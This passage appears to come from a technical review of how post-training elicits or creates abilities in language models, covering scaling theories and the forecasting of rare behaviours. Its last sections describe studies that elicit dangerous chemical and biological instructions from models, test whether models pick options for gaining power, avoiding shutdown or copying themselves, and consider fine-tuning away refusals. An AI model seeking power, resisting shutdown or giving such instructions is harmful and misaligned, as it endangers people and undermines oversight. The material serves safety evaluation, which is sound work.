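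Other researchers disagree that this is all reinforcement learning can do. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) summarise the dispute in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They cite a finding that even rewards unrelated to correctness can raise accuracy, which suggests that training brings out what a model learned in pretraining. For the opposing view, they cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who conclude that rewards based on checked answers encourage correct reasoning, and Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), who report that prolonged training lets models solve problems they previously could not.

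Their own experiments, on models with 1.5 billion parameters, contain evidence for both sides. They found 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen mathematics model, always choosing its most probable next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the original model tried each problem 64 times with random sampling, it solved all 29 at least once. It already solved 24% of them on a single random attempt, so they were not very hard for it.

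In a longer run of 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of answer format rose from 30% to 41%. Du, Tang and colleagues regard this as a modest but real gain in reasoning, and formatting can't explain it. But training can also raise a single-attempt score by making solutions the model could already produce more common, so the result is weaker evidence that the model gained a new ability.

How far the negative findings extend depends on the length and size of the training runs. Yue and colleagues compared training algorithms using 2,000 problems, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 to reason on a far larger scale. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and leave open whether more training, better exploration or interaction over many steps would give a different result.

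### Reweighting what a model can already reach

Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a new ability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with limited attempts, search and training. They propose that training elicits an ability if it makes behaviours already in this set more likely, and creates one if it adds new behaviours to the set.

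Their argument starts from a standard form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of such training is

q(y) = p(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) is the original probability of answer y, q(y) is its probability after training, R(y) is its reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies the original probability, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero.

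For example, suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in a thousand attempts will now be right about 96% of the time, but one that was right once in a billion will still be right only about 0.002% of the time. Reweighting can therefore produce what looks like a sudden new ability only if the model already succeeded often enough.

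Li and Liu argue that the training method alone doesn't determine whether training creates an ability or elicits one the model already had. Supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if the examples come from a stronger model or an extensive search. Reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing abilities when a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but it can create new ones when search or tools lead the model to solutions it would otherwise never have found.

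The definition depends on a budget, such as the number of attempts a tester allows. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the solution is within reach for a tester who allows ten thousand attempts but not for one who allows ten. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support as a way to diagnose cases, with no single correct measurement. A claim that training created an ability therefore has to specify the budget, just as a claim about when an ability emerges has to specify the test.

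Long tasks make it even harder to say whether training created an ability or elicited it. Suppose a solution has 40 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It can do every step, but it would complete the whole solution only about once in a trillion attempts. Training that makes each step reliable adds no new kind of step, yet it makes the whole solution reachable for the first time. Li and Liu's definition counts this as creation, while someone who looks only at the individual steps would call it elicitation.

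### Why weak models gain less from rewards

The formula describes the ideal result of training, but in a real run the model has to produce a correct answer before training can reinforce it. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training strengthens those that score better than the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, they score the same and training strengthens none of them. With groups of eight, a model that is right 5% of the time has a 34% chance of producing at least one correct answer, while a model that is right 0.01% of the time has a 0.08% chance.

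In *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training on four Qwen models that take images as well as text. The table gives the models' average scores, in percent, on four sets of visual mathematics problems.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
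| Qwen2-VL 7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

The weakest model gained only about one point from GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning worked better than GRPO for the three weaker models and slightly worse for the strongest. Fine-tuning before GRPO also improved GRPO's results, though it helped the strongest model least. Yu and colleagues explain this by noting that weak models produce few correct answers.

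That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it here is indirect. A model that averages 30% does not seem short of correct answers, although some are guesses on multiple-choice questions. The fine-tuning examples also contained reasoning written by larger Qwen models, so fine-tuning's advantage may come partly from teaching. The locked models give cleaner evidence because the researchers knew that the ability was present and that a lack of early successes was holding back training.

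Reinforcement learning and training on worked examples can give different thresholds for emergence in the same series of models. Worked examples can move a weak checkpoint above chance when reinforcement learning would leave it at chance. A forecaster who used only reinforcement learning to bring out abilities would place the threshold too high.

### What changes inside the model

Behaviour alone can't show whether training strengthened an existing mechanism or built a new one, so some researchers examine the network's internal activity. Du, Tang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a line break or an arithmetic sign. They trained a single autoencoder on activity from the model before reinforcement learning and from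 its later checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

During a short training run on mathematics, only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in layers near the output. The features that grew stronger marked arithmetic signs, the edges of formulas and the start of new steps. Features for the objects and units in the problems became weaker. Around 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

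Du, Tang and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the activity of the original model, without training it. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, compared with 18% after reinforcement learning. The share in the required format rose from 9% to 60%, compared with 53%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less in both cases. The short run therefore mostly improved how the model presented answers it could already find, but a tester with a strict grading program would have recorded a large gain in mathematics.

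The results for reasoning are less clear. Removing a small set of arithmetic features greatly reduced the model's accuracy, so the model evidently relied on them. But adding those features to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from training. Du, Tang and colleagues think that reasoning depends on a process the model must sustain over many steps, which a fixed addition to its activity cannot reproduce. Training may therefore have changed how the model uses its existing features.

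A model can also have an ability before ordinary prompts can elicit it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park and colleagues tracked small image generators as they learned from artificial data. By intervening in the network, they could make a model control a concept at a point in training when ordinary prompts still could not. The model had thus learned the concept before it learned to connect prompts to it. Because these were toy image models, the result shows that such a delay is possible, but not how common it is in language models.

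Work on fine-tuning suggests something similar. Greenblatt and colleagues cite experiments by Jain and colleagues (2023) on artificial tasks, in which fine-tuning made mostly superficial changes that further training could easily undo. Partly for this reason, they also tested models with a lock built in from the start.

### What the rank-1 result leaves open

These findings help interpret the rank-1 corrections that moved the MMLU threshold in OpenLLaMA. A more extreme experiment supports the idea that the models already had most of what they needed. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands can recover 95%. A hundred 32-bit parameters can store at most 3,200 bits, which is far too little for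 much new knowledge, so the trained models must have drawn on what was already in the network.

The success of a rank-1 correction does not rule out teaching, because the correction had plenty of room for anything the model could have learned from the MMLU answers. In a model with 32 layers and four adapted matrices of 4,000 by 4,000 in each, a rank-1 correction has about a million trainable numbers. MMLU has about 15,000 four-option questions, and each answer carries at most two bits, so all the answers together carry at most about 30,000 bits, or 0.03 bits per trainable number. Donoway and colleagues found that when training teaches a new ability, small corrections begin to fall behind full fine-tuning only above about one bit per trainable number.

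The small amount of training data is stronger evidence of elicitation than the low rank is. The answers to 400 questions contain at most 800 bits of information, so on MMLU, training more likely drew out knowledge the model already had than taught it new knowledge.

Fine-tuning may have switched on a mechanism the weak checkpoints already had for matching an answer to its letter, or it may have built one from simpler parts. A small change spread over every layer could do either. Repeated attempts can't show which happened, because guessing soon produces the right letter. Researchers could reorder the answer options to see whether a checkpoint below the threshold follows the text of an answer at all, or compare its internal features before and after rank-1 training.

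If the mechanism existed before fine-tuning, a better prompt than those Snell and colleagues tried might have brought the weaker checkpoints above chance. If fine-tuning had to build it, a tester without access to the weights would not have found the ability with any prompt.

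## Skill-frequency models: when a rare skill is learned and when it shows

Weak checkpoints may fail multiple-choice questions with lettered answers simply because such questions are rare in ordinary text. Skill-frequency theories relate how often a skill is useful for predicting the training data to how much data it takes to learn. In the simplest theory, a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as much data. These theories also explain how total loss can fall smoothly while individual skills appear suddenly. They do not cover fine-tuning, but it can be added in at least two ways. Fine-tuning could add to the number of examples seen, or it could supply a missing second skill. The second version fits the experiments better, but neither reproduces the logarithmic effect of data that Snell and colleagues measured.

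### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from three assumptions. Predicting text breaks down into many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and a network has either learned a given one or not. Some reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network learns them in order of usefulness. Their frequencies follow a power law, so the k-th most common skill helps on a share of training examples equal to

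p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, unrelated to the α in the emergence law, and ζ(α+1) makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose the loss on an example is b before the network learns the relevant skill and a afterwards. A network with the n most common skills then has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) · (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …)

The sum covers the skills the network still lacks. Replacing it with an integral gives

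L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1)) · n^−α

Each new skill lowers the loss in one jump, but the jumps are small and numerous, so the curve looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues relate skills to model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then has room for N/c skills, and the gap between its loss and the floor, a, shrinks as N^−α.

When data is the limit, they assume that a network needs τ examples that use a skill in order to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D · p_k uses of skill k, so the network learns the skill once D reaches

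D = τ / p_k

If τ is 1,000, a skill that helps on one token in a million takes a billion training tokens to learn, and one that helps on one token in a billion takes a trillion. The rarest skill the network learns has rank n ∝ (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)). Substituting this rank into the formula for L(n) shows that the loss above the floor falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.4, a network with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many skills, which cuts the loss above the floor by a factor of 2.5, while a network trained on ten times the data learns only about five times as many, which cuts it by a factor of 1.9.

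This argument fits training that goes over a fixed dataset several times, but developers of language models mostly use each text once. For single-pass training, Michaud and colleagues get the same exponent by assuming that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k.

"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" tests its theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. Part of the input identifies the subtask, and the network must determine whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100 others, is odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. The exponent for model size was close to the predicted one. But with more training steps, loss fell faster than the theory predicts, with an exponent of about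 0.45 instead of 0.29. In versions of the problem with a small α, loss also fell much faster than predicted as the amount of data increased.

The evidence from language models is much weaker. Loss in most of the Pythia series fell with an exponent of 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall as k^−1.083. To check this, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. The tokens in one group, for example, continued numbered sequences. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, which is compatible with the prediction because the method's uncertainty is at least 0.2. But this rough match is weak evidence, because the same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial problem, where the true exponent was −1.4.

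Most tokens also improved at several model sizes instead of one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, but they concede that a smooth process without separate skills might be a simpler explanation. On their account, benchmark performance jumps if the benchmark depends on one skill or on several of similar frequency, and improves gradually if the skills have very different frequencies. They also suggest forecasting when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help to predict the training corpus. This would also require a value for τ, which the theory does not supply.

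### Sudden skills from gradual training

The quantization model assumes that networks learn skills suddenly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the suddenness from ordinary gradual training. In their theory the strength of each skill is the product of two parameters, which stand for two layers of a network. The speed at which one parameter grows is proportional to the size of the other. While both are small, almost nothing happens. Then each speeds up the other until the skill approaches full strength. The resulting curve is a sigmoid:

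R_k(T) / S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−2·η·S·p_k·T))

R_k(T) is the strength of skill k after training time T, R_k(0) its strength at the start, S its full strength and η the learning rate. The frequency p_k appears only in the product p_k · T, so skills that start at the same strength all follow the same curve, stretched in time in proportion to 1/p_k.

For example, suppose a common skill and one that is ten times rarer both start at 0.1% of full strength. In suitable units, the common skill reaches 10% at time 4.7 and 90% at time 9.1, while the rare one reaches 10% at time 47 and 90% at time 91. When the common skill is at 90%, the rare one is at 0.25%, which is more than double its starting strength but still too low for any ordinary test to detect.

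Total loss is the sum of the losses on all skills, weighted by frequency, and it falls smoothly with the same exponents as in the quantization model. Nam and colleagues add an exponent for compute, which they define as network size multiplied by training time. When compute is split optimally between the two, reducible loss falls as compute to the power −α/(α+2).

Nam and colleagues fitted the theory to a two-layer network that had learned a single skill, then used it to predict how another network would learn five skills of different frequency. The predicted order and timing matched well. The network needed about 800 examples to learn a skill, which also gave them a value for τ. With d examples of a skill, for d below 800, the theory predicts a relative strength of 1 − √(1 − d/800), which is 29% for 400 examples and 68% for 720. Real networks changed more abruptly. Nam and colleagues suspect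 that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the common ones. A small transformer also learned each skill after a time proportional to 1/p_k, where p_k is the skill's frequency. These results all come from the artificial parity problem, in which the skills do not interact.

The delay comes from having more than one layer, as Nam, Lee and colleagues explain in *Position* (2025). In a single-layer model, every skill starts to improve at once, along a curve of the form 1 − e^(−pT). When the common skill reached 90% in such a model, the one ten times rarer would already be at 21%, so a tester could anticipate it.

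### Two ways to add fine-tuning

Neither theory covers what happens when someone fine-tunes a network on the rare skill. The two extensions below are original illustrations, not taken from any of the papers. Both assume a skill that helps on one pretraining token in a billion and takes 1,000 examples to learn, so a model needs a trillion tokens to learn it without fine-tuning.

In the counting version, a fine-tuning example is worth exactly as much as a pretraining example that uses the skill. After D tokens of pretraining and m task examples, the model has seen D · p + m uses, so the threshold falls from τ/p to

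D = (τ − m) / p

In the two-skill version, the task needs both knowledge and an answer format, such as picking a letter. Suppose the knowledge helps on one token in 50 million, the format helps on one in a billion, and each takes 1,000 examples to learn. The model has the knowledge after 50 billion tokens but scores at chance until it learns the format at a trillion. Fine-tuning supplies examples of the format and adds almost nothing to the knowledge. The threshold is then the larger of 50 billion tokens and (τ − m)/p, where τ is the number of examples needed to learn the format, m is the number fine-tuning supplies, and p is the format's frequency in pretraining.

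| Fine-tuning examples | Threshold, counting version (tokens) | Threshold, two-skill version (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 100 | 900 billion | 900 billion |
| 500 | 500 billion | 500 billion |
| 900 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 950 | 50 billion | 50 billion |
| 990 | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 50 billion |

For a model of fixed size, training compute is proportional to tokens, so the same factors apply to compute. If a developer increases parameters in proportion to tokens, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, and the 20-fold shift in the last column becomes a 400-fold shift in compute.

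The two versions agree until the format stops being the bottleneck. After that, the shift has no upper limit in the counting version. With 1,000 examples, even an untrained network would learn the skill from fine-tuning alone. In the two-skill version, the shift cannot exceed the ratio between the two thresholds, here 20, however much data is added.

The two explanations also differ on which data would work. The counting explanation requires examples of the skill being tested. If the model is instead missing a format, examples from any subject that use that format will work.

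### What the fine-tuning experiments favour

Transfer between tasks supports the two-skill version. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, practice that was largely reading comprehension was enough to move the MMLU threshold. If this version is right, a test without the lettered format should reveal the knowledge without fine-tuning, and scores on cloze tests, which lack that format, did rise earlier.

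The effect of the amount of data is evidence against simple counting, which predicts that the first examples have little effect and the last few have nearly all of it. To compare this prediction with the emergence law, which is in nats, suppose that the reducible loss at the ordinary threshold is 1 nat and that it falls with data to the power −0.077, the value the quantization model gives for Pythia. The first 500 examples would raise the threshold loss by 0.05 nats, and the next 490 would raise it by 0.37.

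In the law that Snell and colleagues fitted, the threshold is a power of the logarithm of the number of examples. Over the range of their experiments, this law curves the other way, with each further example raising the threshold by less than the one before. In the earlier invented fit, going from 500 to 1,000 examples raised the threshold by 0.09 nats, and adding another 1,000 raised it by only 0.11.

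MMLU allows a more direct check of the counting version. The weakest OpenLLaMA checkpoints stayed at chance even after fine-tuning on all the data, so under this version the skill must need more examples than the whole set contains. Fine-tuning on a sixteenth of the set would then lower the threshold by less than 7%. But Snell and colleagues saw scores rise above chance within the 3B run after fine-tuning on subsets about that small, and this run ended at less than half the compute at which prompted models rose above chance. The comparison is rough because the prompted models past the threshold were also larger, but a reduction of more than half is much larger than 7%.

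The two-skill version predicts that the shift stops once the model has learned the format, but the bend in the OpenLLaMA experiments kept moving as the training set grew. A benchmark as broad as MMLU probably needs many small skills besides the format, some of which take ten examples to learn and others ten thousand. If these requirements are spread evenly on a log scale, each tenfold increase in data adds about the same number of skills. If each skill also moves the threshold by a similar amount, the threshold shifts logarithmically with data. Nobody has tested this explanation, and many other mechanisms could produce a logarithmic shift over such a short range.

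Experiments on transfer give further reason to doubt that pretraining and fine-tuning examples simply add together. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much extra task data a network trained from scratch would need to match a pretrained one. When task data was scarce, this amount grew as a power of both the network's size and the number of fine-tuning examples. Pretraining therefore in effect multiplies the fine-tuning data, whereas in the counting version it adds D · p examples, however many the tester supplies.

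*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) fits a formula of a similar kind to a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters:

Loss = (h + G) · f^−β + E

Here f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and β and E are constants. The term h shrinks towards zero as pretraining continues, but G, the transfer gap, does not. When G is large, a model needs task data even after unlimited pretraining, whereas in the counting version enough pretraining always suffices. Both studies measured loss, which has no threshold, so their results are relevant to the assumption behind the counting version but not to the size of the shift.

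According to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), developers who save specialist text for fine-tuning need a larger model to match the performance they would get by mixing that text into pretraining. An example can therefore help less in fine-tuning than in pretraining when the aim is to teach a whole field. The reverse seems likely for an answer format, because a few hundred examples in a row give a clearer signal than the same examples scattered over a trillion tokens.

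### Difficulty, dependence and model size

The formula τ/p treats all skills as equally hard, which they are not. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, derive a learning time that takes difficulty into account:

time ∝ κ / p

Here κ is the difficulty of a skill given what the network can already do. For example, computing the eighth power of a number is hard to learn directly, but much easier for a network that can already square, since it only has to square three times. If harder skills also need more examples, so that the skill of rank k needs k^δ times as many as the first, the data exponent changes from α/(α+1) to α/(α+1+δ).

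Networks trained on 64 independent parity tasks learned the more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Minniti and colleagues then built 32 tasks that each combined a unique part with a part shared by all of them. The loss on one of these tasks dropped, paused at half a bit when the network had learned only one part, and dropped again when it learned the other. The pause was visible because either part alone determines the answer in half of all cases. On a multiple-choice test answered by letter, a network that has the knowledge but hasn't learned the answer format can't use that knowledge to pick the right letter, so the loss would stay flat, as it did on MMLU.

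The training data can reverse the order in which networks learn skills. When a composite task came up 1.1 times as often as the simpler task it built on, networks learned the simpler one first. When it came up five times as often, they mostly learned the composite task first, apparently by a more direct route. None of these experiments used natural language on a large scale.

Dependence between skills suggests a third way that fine-tuning could move a threshold. Practice on a prerequisite lowers κ for every skill that builds on it, so the threshold could move without any examples of the target task. Donoway and colleagues found this kind of saving when they first taught a model a related skill.

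Rarity also delays learning less than the simple formula implies. In the parity experiments by Michaud and colleagues, the time to learn a subtask grew as p^−0.81, so a subtask ten times rarer took about 6.5 times as long. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other, and the rare one took only about twice as long. The network began to improve quickly on the rare task just as it finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect and attribute it to competition between the tasks. Some optimisers give every parameter a step of about the same size, however weak the signal. Until the common task is learned, it determines the direction of nearly all these steps; afterwards, the rare task does. In a simplified simulation, learning time grew as 1/p under plain gradient descent, grew more slowly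 under the optimiser Adam, and levelled off at twice the common task's time under a method that uses only the sign of each gradient. Michaud and colleagues used Adam, which may be why they measured p^−0.81 instead of 1/p.

If the order of learning depends on how difficult skills are and which skills build on others, different language models should learn skills in a similar order, even when their training data differ. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 small tasks through the first trillion tokens of training in four model families, from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and multistep arithmetic late. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders averaged 0.81. It was 0.87 between Amber, trained mainly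 on ordinary text, and Crystal, trained on a mixture with much more code.

Some tasks chained simpler ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. The chained task appeared no earlier than its parts in 54 of 76 comparisons, before one of them in 19, and before both in three, so the dependence is only a tendency. The order in which skills appeared was stable across models only when Liu and colleagues defined learning as reaching a fixed accuracy. When they used a fraction of each model's own best score instead, agreement dropped substantially. They did not measure how often each skill occurs in the corpora, so similar skill frequencies across corpora could explain part of the agreement.

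The thresholds also depend on model size. In the quantization model, size and data separately limit the number of skills a network can learn, and the tighter limit determines the total. Michaud and colleagues note that in practice larger networks also learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines the two limits smoothly instead of applying only the tighter one.

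For facts, the threshold frequency, which is how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to learn it, seems to fall as models grow. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what models learn changes abruptly, both as the model grows and as the share of knowledge-rich text rises, and that a power law links the threshold frequency to model size. The quantization model implies such a law, because a network with room for N/c skills learns every skill more frequent than a cut-off proportional to N^−(α+1). *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also treats recall as a frequency cut-off that falls as models grow, and uses this to derive a power law for the share of facts a model can recall. The derivation needs three separate power laws, but the data show only their combined effect.

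### The same skill under different random seeds

The formula D = τ/p gives each skill a single threshold, but two training runs can fall on opposite sides of it even when they differ only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped.

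Researchers who train one model per size can therefore see a steady rise or a sudden jump, depending on luck. If 30% of runs at some size learn a skill, a single run will miss it 70% of the time, while ten runs will all miss it only about 3% of the time. There was also a real minimum, since networks with one layer never succeeded, however wide they were. Still, the smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most did. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong grading with a continuous measure of error, so the grading did not create the groups.

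Their MMLU experiment is directly relevant to the two-skill version. They took Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on news text with some MMLU questions mixed in. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%, far below chance, because the models did not give a valid letter. With 10%, one group of runs stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With over 20%, every run gave valid answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version gave valid answers in every run at 10%.

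A model was thus more likely to learn the format when it occurred more often, and the larger model needed fewer examples. Most of the knowledge was presumably in the layers that Zhao and colleagues had not reset, though no run recovered the original model's full score. Resetting two layers differs from ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns format and knowledge at the same time.

Frequent examples do not guarantee that a model learns a skill either. In a test of how models form English questions, models in some of the 80 runs learned a shortcut based on word order, even when every training sentence favoured the correct grammatical rule.

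Such a run can lack very little. Baherwani and colleagues compared the first Pythia checkpoint that solved a task with the checkpoint just before it. They took the attention patterns, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each position, from 16 of the later checkpoint's attention heads and copied only these into the earlier one. This recovered most of the difference between the two. The earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else the task required, although its answers did not show it. The tasks were narrow, such as completing a repeated sequence, and the researchers tested them on single examples.

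The OpenLLaMA thresholds come from one training run at each model size, so luck may account for some of the error in the emergence law's predictions. On a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, good and bad luck with individual facts should largely cancel out, but luck with the answer format would not, because every question depends on it.

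## Forecasts from untuned behaviour and how much they understate

Skill-frequency theories depend on how often a skill helps to predict the training text. Many safety forecasts instead use how often a finished model shows some behaviour when people use it. Researchers can extrapolate this rate from a small test to far more queries, often to within a factor of ten. But the result holds only for the model as tested and doesn't show what a fine-tuned copy would do. Forecasts for agents also depend on elicitation, and some made in early 2025 for simple agents were more than 20 points too low within a year.

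### Two kinds of frequency

How often something appears in training text can differ greatly from how often a model produces it. Chemistry is common in training text, so a model may know a lot about toxic substances. But it may explain how to make one in response to only one request in a million, because its developer trained it to refuse. Conversely, a format for calling tools may rarely appear on the web, while an assistant trained to use it produces it routinely.

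A forecast from skill frequency predicts how much pretraining a model needs to learn something. The simplest version, τ/p, assumes that pretraining supplies all the examples. A forecast from behaviour frequency predicts how often a finished model will do something over many queries. It needs no theory of learning, but it assumes that the weights stay fixed and that later queries resemble the tested ones.

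Someone who confuses the two might conclude that a model lacks a skill because it rarely shows it.

### From a small test to many queries

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then serve billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from the small test how the model will behave across the billions. They give each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows a given behaviour. A tester can estimate p from many sampled replies or from the model's token probabilities, even if the first reply to every query is harmless.

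Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest p. To forecast those, the researchers convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, the top scores from many distributions follow a simple pattern. If ψₙ is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

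log(1/n) = a · ψₙ + b

Jones and colleagues fit the constants a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. In terms of probabilities, the line means that

−log pₙ = A · n^−c

where A and c are positive constants that follow from a and b.

As an invented example, suppose the top query in 100 works once in a million attempts, and the top query in 1,000 works once in 10,000. The power of ten has gone from −6 to −4, and under this law each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds again.

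| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the top query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A tester with 1,000 queries would never have seen one above 0.01%, but should expect one of about 1.7% among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From tests with 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the results for 10,000 or more queries. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, not just the highest. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

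| Quantity predicted | Fit to the ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so a minority of very large misses must account for much of the average error. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Its tendency to overestimate is the better one to have, since an underestimate gives developers false confidence.

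These tests mostly measured the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, because that takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast harmful choices by a model that nobody was attacking. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medicine. The model answered two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability the model would give the harmful option were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 when no test prompt had yet made the model prefer that option. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it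 does when free to act.

The method has been checked only up to about a thousand times the number of test queries, and always with both sets of queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when early attempts fail, a case Jones and colleagues leave to later work.

### Sampling until a model succeeds

Forecasts across model sizes face a similar problem, because a small model's success rate may be too low for an ordinary test to detect. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, deal with this by sampling answers to each problem until a set number r are correct. If that takes K attempts, their estimate of the success rate is

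PU = r / K

They call the method PassUntil. They usually set r to 1 or 2 and stop after about 100,000 attempts, so they can detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

To extrapolate these rates, they start from the fact that loss falls smoothly with model size N. The log-probability of a whole correct answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If the loss on each token falls towards zero as N^−α, the success rate follows

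PU = exp(−c · N^−α)

Here c and α are constants for the task. This has the same form as the law for rare behaviours, with the number of parameters in place of the number of queries. In both cases, log(−log p) falls along a straight line.

Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters. In each series, they used the smaller models to predict the success rate of the largest. One prediction method fits a single curve to the average success rate on a test, and the other fits a separate curve to each problem. For the hardest problems, the second method also uses the loss on correct answers.

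| Test | Actual success rate | Predicted from one curve | Predicted problem by problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), series 1 | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, series 2 | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates, series 2 | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emoji, series 2 | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first prediction was off by 0.05% of the true value, but the last was off by 19%. All four predictions extrapolate only from 1.5 to 2.4 billion parameters. Since the researchers trained every model on up to 20 tokens per parameter, this is about 2.6 times the compute, a shorter lead than the longest ones for the emergence law.

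The law also failed on some tasks. Hu, Liu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, success rates grew faster with model size than the law predicts, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. They suggest that a second, better mechanism takes over in larger models. A curve based on two mechanisms fitted the data better, but they describe this check as superficial.

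Like pass@k, PassUntil is not useful for multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. It also keeps the prompt and the weights fixed. Still, a very low success rate gives some indication of what training might achieve. Under the idealised reweighting formula for reinforcement learning, with the settings from the earlier example, a success rate of one in 100,000 would rise to about 18%. This is only a calculation, because Hu, Liu and colleagues did not train their models on the tasks.

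### A correct forecast that misses the fine-tuned copy

Suppose the invented forecast above is exactly right for two models. The most effective of 100,000 requests gets useful instructions from each model 1.7% of the time. Model A can answer accurately on the subject but almost always refuses. Model B refuses less often, but its answers are usually wrong because it lacks the knowledge. Someone with access to the weights then trains both models to stop refusing.

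| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
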